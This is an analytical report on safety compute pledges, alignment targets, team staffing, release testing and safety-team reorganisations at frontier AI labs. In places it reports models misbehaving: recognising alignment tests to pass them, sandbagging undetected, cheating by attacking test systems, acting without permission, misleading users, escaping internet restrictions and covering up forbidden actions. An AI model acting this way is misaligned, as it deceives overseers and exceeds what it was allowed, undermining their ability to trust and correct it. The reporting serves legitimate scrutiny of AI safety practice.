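Outsiders could check a pledge to give safety research a percentage of compute only if the lab defined the total. The lab would have to specify whether the total grows with its fleet of chips, because a percentage of an old fleet soon becomes trivial. It would also have to specify which compute counts. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) separates the compute a developer uses from the compute it owns, because some labs mainly rent from cloud companies. A lab could also count only its research chips and leave out those that serve customers.

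In September 2026, Anthropic published figures for the share of its AI research and development compute that went to safety. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that the share was about 6% in a sample week in July. For research that AI agents carried out themselves, it was 12%. In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary wrote instead that 6 to 12% of Anthropic's "computing resources" had gone to "safety monitoring". That wording implies a larger total than research compute and a narrower kind of work than safety as a whole.

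If Anthropic's research compute is roughly the 66% of its bill that went on training, research and internal use, then 6% of that compute is about 4% of everything the company runs. That is much less than 20%, but about three times the 1.3% of OpenAI's fleet that its pledge would have shrunk to by the same month, on the more generous reading and at the illustrative growth rate. OpenAI may have given safety more than it promised.

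A lab could stop safety's share of computing power from shrinking by promising to keep it constant, but it would have to commit chips before anyone knows how useful the research will be. Gan finds that such a commitment has little downside under the constant-share rules he tested, unless safety work also advances capability, which much alignment work does.

The pledge would also need a minimum for each quarter or year, so that the company couldn't leave all the promised computing power to the end. Otherwise, a team could have a generous average over four years and still be unable to run an experiment when it needed to. Published results should cover the same quarter or year. Anthropic's covered 13 to 20 July, and one week may not be typical if a large training run or a burst of safety tests falls in it.

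The lab would also have to say which work counts. Infobae reports that Anthropic included alignment, interpretability and evaluations. According to Soni, when compute served safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work. This makes the 6% figure conservative, and means it can't be compared directly with OpenAI's "safety efforts across the entire company".

Finally, someone outside the lab would have to check the records. OpenAI's announcement named nobody to do this. Anthropic's percentages also came from the company alone, but its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a plan for embedded evaluators to monitor such figures. A comparable safety percentage for Google DeepMind is hard to find. Epoch AI estimates the total compute that DeepMind, Meta's superintelligence lab and three other developers use for research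 and for running their models. Outsiders can use these totals to calculate safety's share, but they still depend on the labs to disclose how much compute goes to safety.

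## Fast-growing alignment groups and the results expected of them

A lab that gives an alignment group more people and chips usually says what results it expects, and sometimes sets a deadline. OpenAI and Anthropic have both set dates for solving problems that had no known solution at the time.

### Targets and deadlines

In July 2023, OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment. It would consider the problem solved once its evidence and arguments convinced the machine learning and safety community. This standard is reasonable but loose, since it includes no test for a model to pass. OpenAI also called the goal incredibly ambitious and said success wasn't guaranteed.

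OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted ten months, and alignment is still an open problem. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), wrote in *An Alien Mind* that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, was more pessimistic in a series of lectures late that year. The podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026) writes in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that Christiano thinks nobody can yet count on any of the available fixes for models that cheat, lie and manipulate people.

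OpenAI still plans to have an automated researcher do most of the alignment work, but it is behind schedule. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company met the goal it set in autumn 2025 of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026. This is a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI itself judged whether it had met the goal. It hopes to have a full automated AI researcher by March 2028, eight months after the date by which it had once hoped to solve the whole alignment problem.

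Anthropic's best-known target is that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, a goal its chief executive, Dario Amodei, set in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025. In the longer term, he hoped for a check-up, something like a brain scan, that would probably reveal whether a model tended to lie, seek power or give in to jailbreaks. He bet strongly that the field would get there in five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. But he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, so by his own estimates the full scan might come years after the models that most needed checking.

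Anthropic's researchers still had a long way to go. They had found more than 30 million concepts in one mid-sized model, but Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more. Results were more encouraging in an exercise where one team planted a flaw in a model and several others found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. But those teams knew there was a flaw to look for, which makes the task easier than checking a new model. It will also be hard to judge whether the 2027 goal has been met, because Amodei didn't define "most" or "reliably".

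In *The Checklist* (2024), Sam Bowman, who led a safety research group at Anthropic, tied the company's safety goals to its models' levels of ability rather than to calendar dates. Before AI could replace people in every job they can do remotely, Anthropic would need to have largely solved alignment training for such a system and have monitoring strong enough to prevent serious harm even from a model trying to cause it. Once AI reached that level, it would do much of the remaining safety research. The main problems would have to be solved by the time models were broadly superhuman, since Bowman saw little chance of recovering from a major error after that. He wanted the tests for each level of danger to be ready one level early, because a good test takes many attempts to build.

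This kind of deadline follows the danger more closely than a date does, but it is hard to plan around. If Anthropic's capability researchers work faster, its safety researchers have less time, and nobody can tell them how much less. Bowman expected the middle period to begin gradually and ambiguously, and thought it might end abruptly.

Bowman was offering a personal view and expected most of his colleagues to disagree with at least a few major points, so it would be unfair to treat his list as a set of promises. But one of his assumptions has changed. He described the Responsible Scaling Policy as a rule under which Anthropic would pause if it couldn't show that its safeguards were good enough, which would have given late safety work time to catch up. Nathan Calvin, whose list of complaints about Anthropic appears in thezvi's post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, objects that the third version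 of the policy abandons the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. If Calvin is right, a safety group that falls behind can no longer rely on the company to pause while it catches up.

### Open questions and scheduled work

Solving alignment is a very different assignment from testing a model before release because it involves open research questions. More staff may improve the odds of answering them, but a manager can't schedule the answers. Pachocki gives the example of generalisation, or how a model applies what it learned in training to situations it has never met. OpenAI has no satisfactory theory of this, and he doubts that anyone can develop one soon without help from more powerful AI.

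Work tied to a particular model has a clearer end, because a team can finish its report and move on to the next one. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists the tests behind its reports on the GPT-6.2 models. These tests check whether agents get around explicit restrictions, mislead users about obstacles, take destructive actions or carry out unauthorised requests from other agents. Researchers repeat such tests for each generation of models to see whether known problems have returned. Recent work by Anthropic's Alignment team includes an October 2026 report on unintended actions Claude took during tests and internal use.

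An alignment team that only has to deliver test results on time could report misleading ones if the research question behind the test is still open. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recounts that Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0% on Anthropic's existing alignment tests. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When Anthropic's interpretability researchers partly suppressed a pattern in its internal activity associated with this recognition, the rate rose to roughly 8%.

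OpenAI has also found errors in the other direction, with models that often speculated about a test's purpose obeying warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The tests were still informative, since models that scored better on them also tended to behave better in real use.

This puts safety managers in an awkward position. Reports and test results show their superiors that the group is productive, and reports are also easier to divide among new staff. A researcher who works on generalisation may have nothing to show for years, but may still be the person who explains why a recent test was wrong.

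### Why new staff slow a group at first

Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. The staff already doing the work have to train the newcomers, somebody has to divide the tasks again, and everyone has more colleagues to keep informed.

In a group of n people, up to n(n−1)/2 pairs might need to talk to each other. Ten people make 45 pairs and 40 people make 780, so a group four times as large has about 17 times as many pairs. If a manager splits the 40 into four teams of ten, the number falls to 180 pairs within the teams, plus six between the team leaders. The split works well when the tasks are separate, such as testing for biological risks and testing for cyberattacks, but less well when everyone is trying to understand why the same model lies.

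Training newcomers can reduce a group's output even if communication takes no time. Suppose 20 experienced researchers, each producing one unit of work a month, take on 20 newcomers. Each newcomer uses 30% of an experienced colleague's time and at first produces 20% of an experienced researcher's output. The experienced staff now produce 20 × 0.7 = 14 units a month and the newcomers 20 × 0.2 = 4, so total output falls from 20 to 18 even though the group has doubled in size.

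| Stage | Colleague's time used by each newcomer | Each newcomer's output | Group's monthly output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before hiring | None | None | 20 |
| First months | 30% | 20% | 14 + 4 = 18 |
| Break-even | 25% | 25% | 15 + 5 = 20 |
| Later | 10% | 70% | 18 + 14 = 32 |
| Fully trained | None | 100% | 20 + 20 = 40 |

If the first stage lasts three months, the group loses six units of work, which it makes up in two weeks once output reaches 32. Hiring therefore makes sense for a four-year programme but not for a report due next month. These numbers are invented, and changing them can change the result. If each newcomer took 15% of a colleague's time instead of 30%, output would rise to 21 immediately.

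Alignment groups may have to spend more time training new staff than most groups do, because they often recruit people from outside the field. In its 2023 announcement, OpenAI told machine learning experts who had never worked on alignment that it was time to switch, and the engineers whom labs moved to safety in 2026 were in much the same position. A good engineer can probably run experiments within days but takes longer to learn which ones are worth running, and the people who can teach this have the least time to spare.

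Brooks was writing about software, and he admitted that his law was an outrageous oversimplification. Research on scientific teams supports a milder version. *Research groups: How big should they be?* (Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker, 2015) studied 398 heads of life-science groups in Britain and found that larger groups published more, but doubling a group's size less than doubled its output. *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2019) examined more than 65 million papers, patents and software products and found that small teams were more likely to open new directions, and large ones to develop existing ideas.

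Neither study followed a group through the months after it hired people, so neither tests Brooks's main claim. Large and small teams may also choose different problems to begin with. Even so, the findings suggest that a big alignment group would help a lab with a well-understood programme of tests more than a lab that still needs a new idea.

AI agents may already be reducing the work of training newcomers. OpenAI's research teams have held office hours where colleagues could get help with failing experiments. According to OpenAI's own post, attendance fell on several teams, and one stopped the sessions. Fortune (2026) went further, reporting that several teams had stopped because agents now did much of this work. If newcomers can take routine questions to an agent, the 30% in the example may be too high.

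### How a near deadline changes the research

Google DeepMind's interpretability team once aimed to reverse-engineer neural networks completely, by working out what their parts do and how these produce the networks' behaviour. In December 2025 it announced that it had dropped this focus for what it called pragmatic interpretability. Its researchers now start from a problem that matters for making AGI go well, find a task on today's models that would show progress, and try the simplest method first. They can still explore out of curiosity, but they aim to stop after two weeks and look for a task that would confirm what they have found. If they can't find one, they move on.

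This was partly because the team thinks AGI could plausibly arrive in two to five years. It wants its work to produce results within about ten years, and it particularly values those that would be useful by the time AGI arrives.

The team had also been disappointed by its results, and says it would want quick feedback even if AGI were 20 years away. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, tools that break down a model's internal activity into separate concepts. The researchers improved the tools' technical scores but couldn't tell how much a better score mattered. They learned much more from practical tasks, where autoencoders were good at finding unexpected things inside a model. But the team's prediction that detectors built with autoencoders would cope better with unfamiliar data mostly proved false. The team cut back the work. In the Sonnet 4.5 case, autoencoders did not outperform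 the most effective method, which came from a single pair of contrasting prompts.

Anthropic's interpretability team moved the same way. Bowman had described its deep effort to understand how models work as one of the company's main distinguishing bets on safety. Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the team now focused more on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside new basic research on how models think and generalise.

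Lindsey's reasons concern current models more than forecasts. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier versions at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read that reasoning may miss more. This makes methods that inspect a model's internal activity more urgent. Claude and other AI systems had also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. These incidents had to be explained, and the explanation often depended on what was happening inside the model at the time.

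*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises the change. It argues that interpretability takes a lot of resources, and that practical tests compare it with methods that need fewer resources and never look inside the model. Researchers then keep whichever method performs best, even if it teaches them little about how models work. DeepMind answers that a practical task can itself measure understanding. For instance, researchers can hide a goal in a model and see whether colleagues who don't know the goal can find it.

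Researchers also disagree about how much they are giving up. Amodei thought a reliable scan was achievable. Neel Nanda, a founder of the field and a member of DeepMind's team, once hoped for something similar, but Wiblin reports that he now thinks the most ambitious version is probably dead. Nanda's doubts make the change of direction look sensible for any one team. It would be more worrying if every lab did the same, because nobody would then be working on a method that needs ten years of work. DeepMind's team doesn't want ambitious research to stop, and calls it one bet among several. Universities may be a better place for it, since Amodei points out that academics can study many of the basic questions without huge amounts of compute.

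### AI agents in place of staff

Labs hope to avoid choosing between slow hiring and narrower research by giving more of the work to AI. Pachocki writes that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics research but is prioritising automated AI research, including alignment research, because it is more urgent.

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours of running time as an agent-workday. Before June, it had used fewer agent-workdays than human workdays. At the August rate, a safety group of 20 people would have 62 agent-workdays of help each day.

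That is far from equivalent to 62 more researchers, because the measure counts how long agents run, whether or not they produce anything useful, and one person may have several running at once. It also covers the whole research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure, and OpenAI gave no separate figure for safety staff. Among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention. The highest-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote. Agents therefore take up some staff time, as the newcomers in Brooks's argument do, though they don't need months to become useful.

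Agents already do some alignment work better than people. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten known faults in models, including deception and excessive flattery. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained the faulty model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and used the test scores to improve its next attempt. The researchers also gave 28 experienced people up to eight hours to develop methods for the same tests. The agents' best methods beat the people's methods. They also worked on a test the agents hadn't trained for and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Giving the agents human ideas to start from made no difference.

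All ten faults already had public tests, which suits agents that can retry many times, and people might have done better with weeks instead of hours. But this kind of work takes up much of a safety team's time, and the experiment suggests that a lab could soon automate a good deal of it.

The main objection is that safety research shouldn't depend on the systems it studies. A model with bad aims could sabotage the research or hide a fault like its own. Even a well-meaning model could make a subtle mistake that its supervisors miss, then repeat it across hundreds of projects. Chen and colleagues accept that automation is riskier for work that people can't judge objectively, such as designing ways to supervise models that know more than their supervisors.

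Carlsmith discussed the problem in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, before he joined Anthropic. He points out that people can judge research directly or judge the process that produced it, and usually do both. He replies to the objection by proposing to begin with research that experiments can check, and to use the results to make it safer to automate the rest. Bowman answers that a lab can get useful work from a model it doesn't fully trust, as long as it monitors the model closely and keeps the highest-stakes decisions for people.

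These replies are convincing for work like the ten faults but weaker for the open questions, where a lab has to trust either its own judgement of the research or its ability to monitor the automated researcher. OpenAI mainly monitors models by reading their written reasoning, and Pachocki says the company can rely on this less and less. He still favours automation, partly because he doubts that people can solve the problem of generalisation soon on their own.

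Capability teams also use agents. If agents speed up alignment and capability research equally, alignment groups will get more done each month but have fewer months before the next model. OpenAI says it can't assume that safety will keep pace.

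## Release dates and the time left for safety testing

Safety teams have the least room for delay in the weeks before a launch. Most of their tests need a finished or nearly finished model, and by then the company may have promised it to customers or planned an event around it.

### From a finished model to a launch

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* applies to every frontier model the company plans to release, to major agents it uses only internally, and to big changes in how people can use an existing model. Staff begin with automated tests of dangerous abilities. Each test has a preset score that suggests the model may have crossed a capability threshold. The testers give the model the best available tools and use a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, to learn what an attacker could get out of it if the refusals failed.

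According to OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group can then decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a "deep dive", which may involve experts attacking the model, tests by an outside organisation, or laboratory studies. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group can ask staff for more evidence that the safeguards work.

Automated tests are the quickest of these steps. Expert review takes longer. When OpenAI asked outside experts to review its methods for testing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, the review took several weeks. Laboratory studies are slower still and don't fit into an ordinary launch schedule. Anthropic (2026) supported a large trial to learn more about biological risks from AI, and reports that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

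When the release date is fixed, delays in training shorten the time for safety testing, and the later steps lose the most. Suppose a lab allows five weeks: one for automated tests, two for expert tests, one for testing safeguards and one for review. If training finishes three weeks late and the release date doesn't move, two weeks remain. The automated tests still take the first, which leaves one week for expert tests, safeguard tests and review that were planned to take four. Problems found on the last day are also the hardest to act on, because fixing them usually means more training and then repeating the tests. The lab can save time by starting tests on earlier versions of the model, but then the final changes get the least testing.

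### Shortened tests at OpenAI

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. Three people familiar with the matter told The Washington Post, in a report reprinted by the Sun Journal, that members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush a new testing procedure to meet the launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. The company had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began, and testers fitted the work into a single week despite complaints from staff.

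A member of the Preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, confirmed that the tests were done in a week. He called the timing "squeezed" but said it had been enough. In April he had agreed with company leaders, including Mira Murati, that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. In the weeks before the tests, the team held rehearsals and booked evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group that there would be little time to analyse the results.

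OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners", though she recognised that the launch had been stressful. She added that OpenAI had held back some multimedia features at first and would allow more time in future.

Both sides agree that OpenAI set the release date before testing GPT-4o for a week, but they disagree about whether a week was enough. Employees had expected the model to pass, so they complained about the process, and nobody in the report describes a danger that the testers missed. The fallback plan is the best evidence in OpenAI's favour, since it meant a bad result could have changed what the company launched without forcing it to cancel. The warning to the Safety Advisory Group is more troubling, because a lab can finish tests sooner by hiring more evaluators but can't speed up its senior reviewers' judgement in the same way.

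In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI now usually allowed days for safety testing, where it had once allowed months (Semafor, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, 2025). City AM, drawing on the same report, wrote that testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 (*OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*). One current tester called the change reckless and said the company should be getting more cautious.

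When the newsletter Obsolete asked about this, OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to the new version of the *Preparedness Framework*, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. The framework partly answers the question, saying that advances in reasoning let OpenAI improve its models with less new training, so it releases them more often and needs automated tests that can keep up, along with occasional deeper checks.

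Comparing six months with a few days probably exaggerates the decline. GPT-4 was a new model, and OpenAI had fewer automated tests then. A later release may be a modest update that can reuse safeguards the company has already tested. But automation helps mainly with the quick tests. OpenAI treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower limit on what a model can do, because people keep finding better ways to use it. A tester with less time is likely to find less, which would lower that limit.

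Both reports are about OpenAI, and they give no basis for saying that it tests for less time than Google, Meta or xAI.

### Deadlines and changing standards at Anthropic

Anthropic's first safety policy called for a comprehensive assessment after every three months of improvements to a model. Anthropic extended the interval to six months in October 2024. The change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that the shorter interval had led teams to test frequently rather than run more thorough tests and develop better methods.

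A lab can also keep to a launch date by changing the standard a model has to meet. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 became the first Anthropic model to require AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections against theft and misuse. Testers had found that it might be able to help novices make biological weapons. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticised the company as the launch approached. In March Anthropic had dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. On 14 May it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders who might steal a model.

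Anthropic justified the second change by arguing that the biological danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting round the safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to that danger. This is plausible, but Anthropic relaxed the standard in the month it first had to meet it, so it will struggle to convince outsiders that the launch didn't influence the decision.

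### Rivals in the written rules

A lab loses more by delaying a release when a competitor is about to release its own model. OpenAI's April 2025 framework covers the case where a rival releases a model with High or Critical abilities and weaker safeguards. OpenAI writes that if it could rigorously confirm this, "we could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It reasons that the rival would already have made the world more dangerous, and that OpenAI's own precautions could then do less about it. For example, a filter that stops criminals from using OpenAI's model for cyberattacks prevents little harm if they can use the rival's.

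Under OpenAI's own conditions, it would have to judge that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The clause still drew criticism, as Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. One problem is that OpenAI's safeguards need only be stronger than those of the least careful developer with a dangerous model. Another is that OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met the conditions, while it is losing customers to the rival.

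Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy more radically in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause if its safeguards weren't good enough. Version 3.0 separates the measures Anthropic will take alone from more ambitious ones that it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic says of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

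Anthropic had also found its thresholds harder to apply than expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. This left Anthropic with a weak case for asking governments and other companies to act.

Anthropic still promises to delay models able to speed up AI research dramatically in two cases. It will hold back such a model if it has a clear lead and can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or if every competitor at that level has strong safety measures that it has not matched. Neither promise applies if a careless competitor is close behind, which is when the pressure to launch would be greatest. In April Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances too. The change log in the July version of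 its *Responsible Scaling Policy* describes the April revisions as mostly clarifications.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund worried that dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules. But they came to see the revision more favourably, partly because the old promise had been weaker than it looked. A footnote in the first version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer bringing the world close to catastrophe. The second version let it do so if any rival had passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

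Williams and Freund thought that keeping the promise and relying on the footnote would have tempted Anthropic to call the extra risk from its models small even when it wasn't. OpenAI's clause creates the same temptation. Anthropic's new version partly guards against it by requiring the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve the risk assessment if a decision to proceed depends heavily on comparison with rivals' risks.

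Under the revision, Anthropic also publishes an overall Risk Report every three to six months instead of with each model. When it releases a significantly more capable model, it discusses how the model affects the last report. This schedule gives assessors time to be thorough, but the public may already have a model when the full assessment appears.

### Launches held back in 2026

Labs had delayed launches for safety before 2026. In 2025 Sam Altman postponed OpenAI's downloadable model for more safety tests because the company couldn't recall it once people had copies, according to *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety* in The Hans India. The 2026 cases were mostly about what models could do to computer systems, or might do without permission.

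In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos only to selected organisations, including Apple. The model could both find and exploit serious security flaws, according to MacRumors (2026). Anthropic later extended the programme, Project Glasswing, to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. A limited release like this lets defenders start repairing their systems while keeping the model from most potential attackers.

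OpenAI faced a similar problem with GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that the model had Critical cyber abilities and would expand its testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the model found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the underlying computer. After the further tests, OpenAI rated Astra Critical, its first model at that level, and released it on 3 September.

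The rating did not forbid Astra's release, because OpenAI concluded that the model's safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm, which is the framework's ordinary test for a release. OpenAI did not cite a rival's model to justify the decision. In tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That left about one request in twelve for other filters and monitors to catch. OpenAI also limited the strongest cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first and planned to give defenders wider access later.

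The tests for misbehaviour by the model itself were also encouraging. OpenAI gave both models extremely hard hacking exercises and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to cheat this way in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

There were reasons for doubt. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. When researchers told it to, Astra could deliberately do badly in tests without being detected, which weakens any assurance based on test results. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI was also still revising its evidence after the launch, and updated some of the alignment tests on 22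 September, according to the change log of Astra's system card (OpenAI, 2026), the technical report published with the model.

The standard itself was open to question. In April 2025 OpenAI expected to update the *Preparedness Framework* before any model reached Critical, but a newer published version is hard to find. The Michael Dukakis Institute praised the company's openness about Astra but objected that OpenAI sets both the scale and the "Critical" threshold and also does the assessing.

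On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the October release of an updated model, GPT-6.1 Astra. CNBC confirmed the decision the same day, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. The model wrote better than GPT-6 Astra and was less likely to give up on difficult work. But it sometimes carried on without asking the user's permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and misled users about what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". She described a trade-off between making a model persist with hard tasks and keeping it within its limits, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model*.

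### Why OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra but not GPT-6.1

OpenAI released a model rated Critical, a rating that measures what a model can do, but then withheld GPT-6.1 because its behaviour fell short of the required standard. A company can manage a dangerous ability by limiting who may use it, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Limiting access is less useful when a model exceeds its instructions, because the model can then harm a trustworthy customer doing ordinary work. Monitors may catch some of these actions, but the reliable remedy is more training.

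It also mattered whether a model behaved better or worse than its predecessor. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra behaved better than the model it replaced. TechRadar's *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* reports that GPT-6.1 was more deceptive than GPT-6. However, the UK institute found GPT-6 Astra worse than its predecessors on one kind of unauthorised action, which complicates the contrast. It is unclear whether OpenAI knew of that result before the launch.

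OpenAI was also under more scrutiny by late September. An agent in training had got round its internet restrictions on the 20th, which led the company to halt some training, and a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue agents. A model known to exceed its permissions would have been hard to defend that week. Jain's explanation may be sincere, but the safety reasons and the public pressure favoured the same decision, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

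Competition seems to explain less. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI slowed its work on GPT-6 Astra in August, days after Anthropic insisted that it did not need to slow its own work. OpenAI began releasing the model just under four weeks after first announcing its concerns, and said that it surpassed Anthropic's best, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). Evidently a lab could slow down alone for a few weeks and stay near the front. Anthropic's argument about falling behind is stronger for a pause of many months.

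Cancelling GPT-6.1 also cost OpenAI comparatively little. In 2024 OpenAI had prepared an older version of GPT-4o in case the tests went badly. In September 2026 it already had GPT-6 Astra on sale, had added two smaller GPT-6 models the week before, and hoped to reuse GPT-6.1's base model in later models. MacRumors reports that by 23 November OpenAI was bringing a GPT-6.2 model to ChatGPT's chat tab. Withholding GPT-6 Astra indefinitely would have cost much more, because OpenAI had nothing comparable to sell in its place.

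## How OpenAI formed, merged and closed its safety teams, 2023 to 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI reorganised its safety staff for at least the fifth time since May 2024. The head of its Safety Systems division left during the reorganisation, and Saachi Jain took over. In August, OpenAI and the Financial Times disagreed publicly about whether one of Jain's teams still existed. Jain had run the division for less than three months when she explained why OpenAI was withholding GPT-6.1 Astra.

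Each time, OpenAI moved the remaining staff to other work inside the company, so it is hard to tell from these changes how many people there work on safety. Zico Kolter, who chairs the board's Safety and Security Committee, gave a rare official figure in spring 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. He said about 200 people worked on safety, according to *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*, from The Verge's trial coverage. Kolter described a Safety Systems team working on guardrails and evaluations, a Preparedness team dealing with the *Preparedness Framework*, and an alignment team helping train models to fit human values. A model policy team wrote the "model spec", OpenAI's description of how its models should behave, and other teams carried out investigations.

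Kolter's figure is more than half of the 373 people Glass.ai found at four labs combined in March 2026. Either Glass.ai missed many people at OpenAI, as OpenAI complained, or Kolter counted more kinds of work.

| Team | Period | Leaders | Size | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | July 2023 to May 2024 | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike | Probably under 30 | OpenAI folded its work into wider research |
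| AGI Readiness | Until October 2024 | Miles Brundage | Unknown | Its staff joined other teams |
| Mission Alignment | September 2024 to early 2026 | Joshua Achiam | Six or seven | Its staff joined other teams |
| Preparedness | From October 2023 | Aleksander Madry, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, Dylan Scandinaro | Unknown | Disputed |
| Safety Systems | Still running | Lilian Weng, Johannes Heidecke, Saachi Jain | Unknown | Under a vice president of research and safety since July 2026 |

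### Superalignment

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work on aligning AI much smarter than people. A reliable headcount for the team is hard to find, but it was probably under 30, since Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that about 30 people across all of OpenAI worked on AGI safety.

In mid-May 2024 Sutskever announced that he was leaving, and Leike resigned a couple of days later. On 17 May Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had dissolved the team they led and would fold it into broader research (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*).

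Leike explained why he left in a series of posts on X. He wrote that over the past years "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny ...". He said he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities, until they reached a breaking point. He wanted OpenAI to spend much more of its effort preparing for the next generations of models, through work on security, monitoring, alignment and AI's effects on society. He ended by asking his former colleagues to bring about the "cultural change" he thought the company needed. The National's *Former OpenAI executive says safety has taken a backseat* (2024) led with this appeal.

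Leike complained about priorities and resources. He did not accuse OpenAI of releasing a dangerous model or breaking one of its own safety rules. Sam Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

Sutskever, who had led the team with Leike, did not make the same public criticism. He wrote in his farewell that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial". This is weak evidence against Leike's account, because a departing co-founder has good reasons to be polite, and Sutskever had voted to remove Altman six months earlier.

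John Schulman, another co-founder, took charge of OpenAI's alignment science after Leike left. In August 2024 he moved to Anthropic, where Leike already worked, becoming the third leader of OpenAI's alignment research to leave in about three months. Some of the Superalignment team's researchers did similar work elsewhere in OpenAI, but no team appears to have taken over its promise to solve superintelligence alignment by mid-2027.

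### AGI Readiness

Miles Brundage's AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI on whether the company and the rest of the world were prepared to manage AGI. It worked on policy and economics, so it had much less to do with training models than Superalignment did. Its size is not public.

In October 2024 Brundage announced that he was leaving and that OpenAI was closing the team. He said he wanted to publish more freely, and to be and appear less biased than he could as an employee. He also wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI, and that he didn't expect OpenAI's leaders to disagree.

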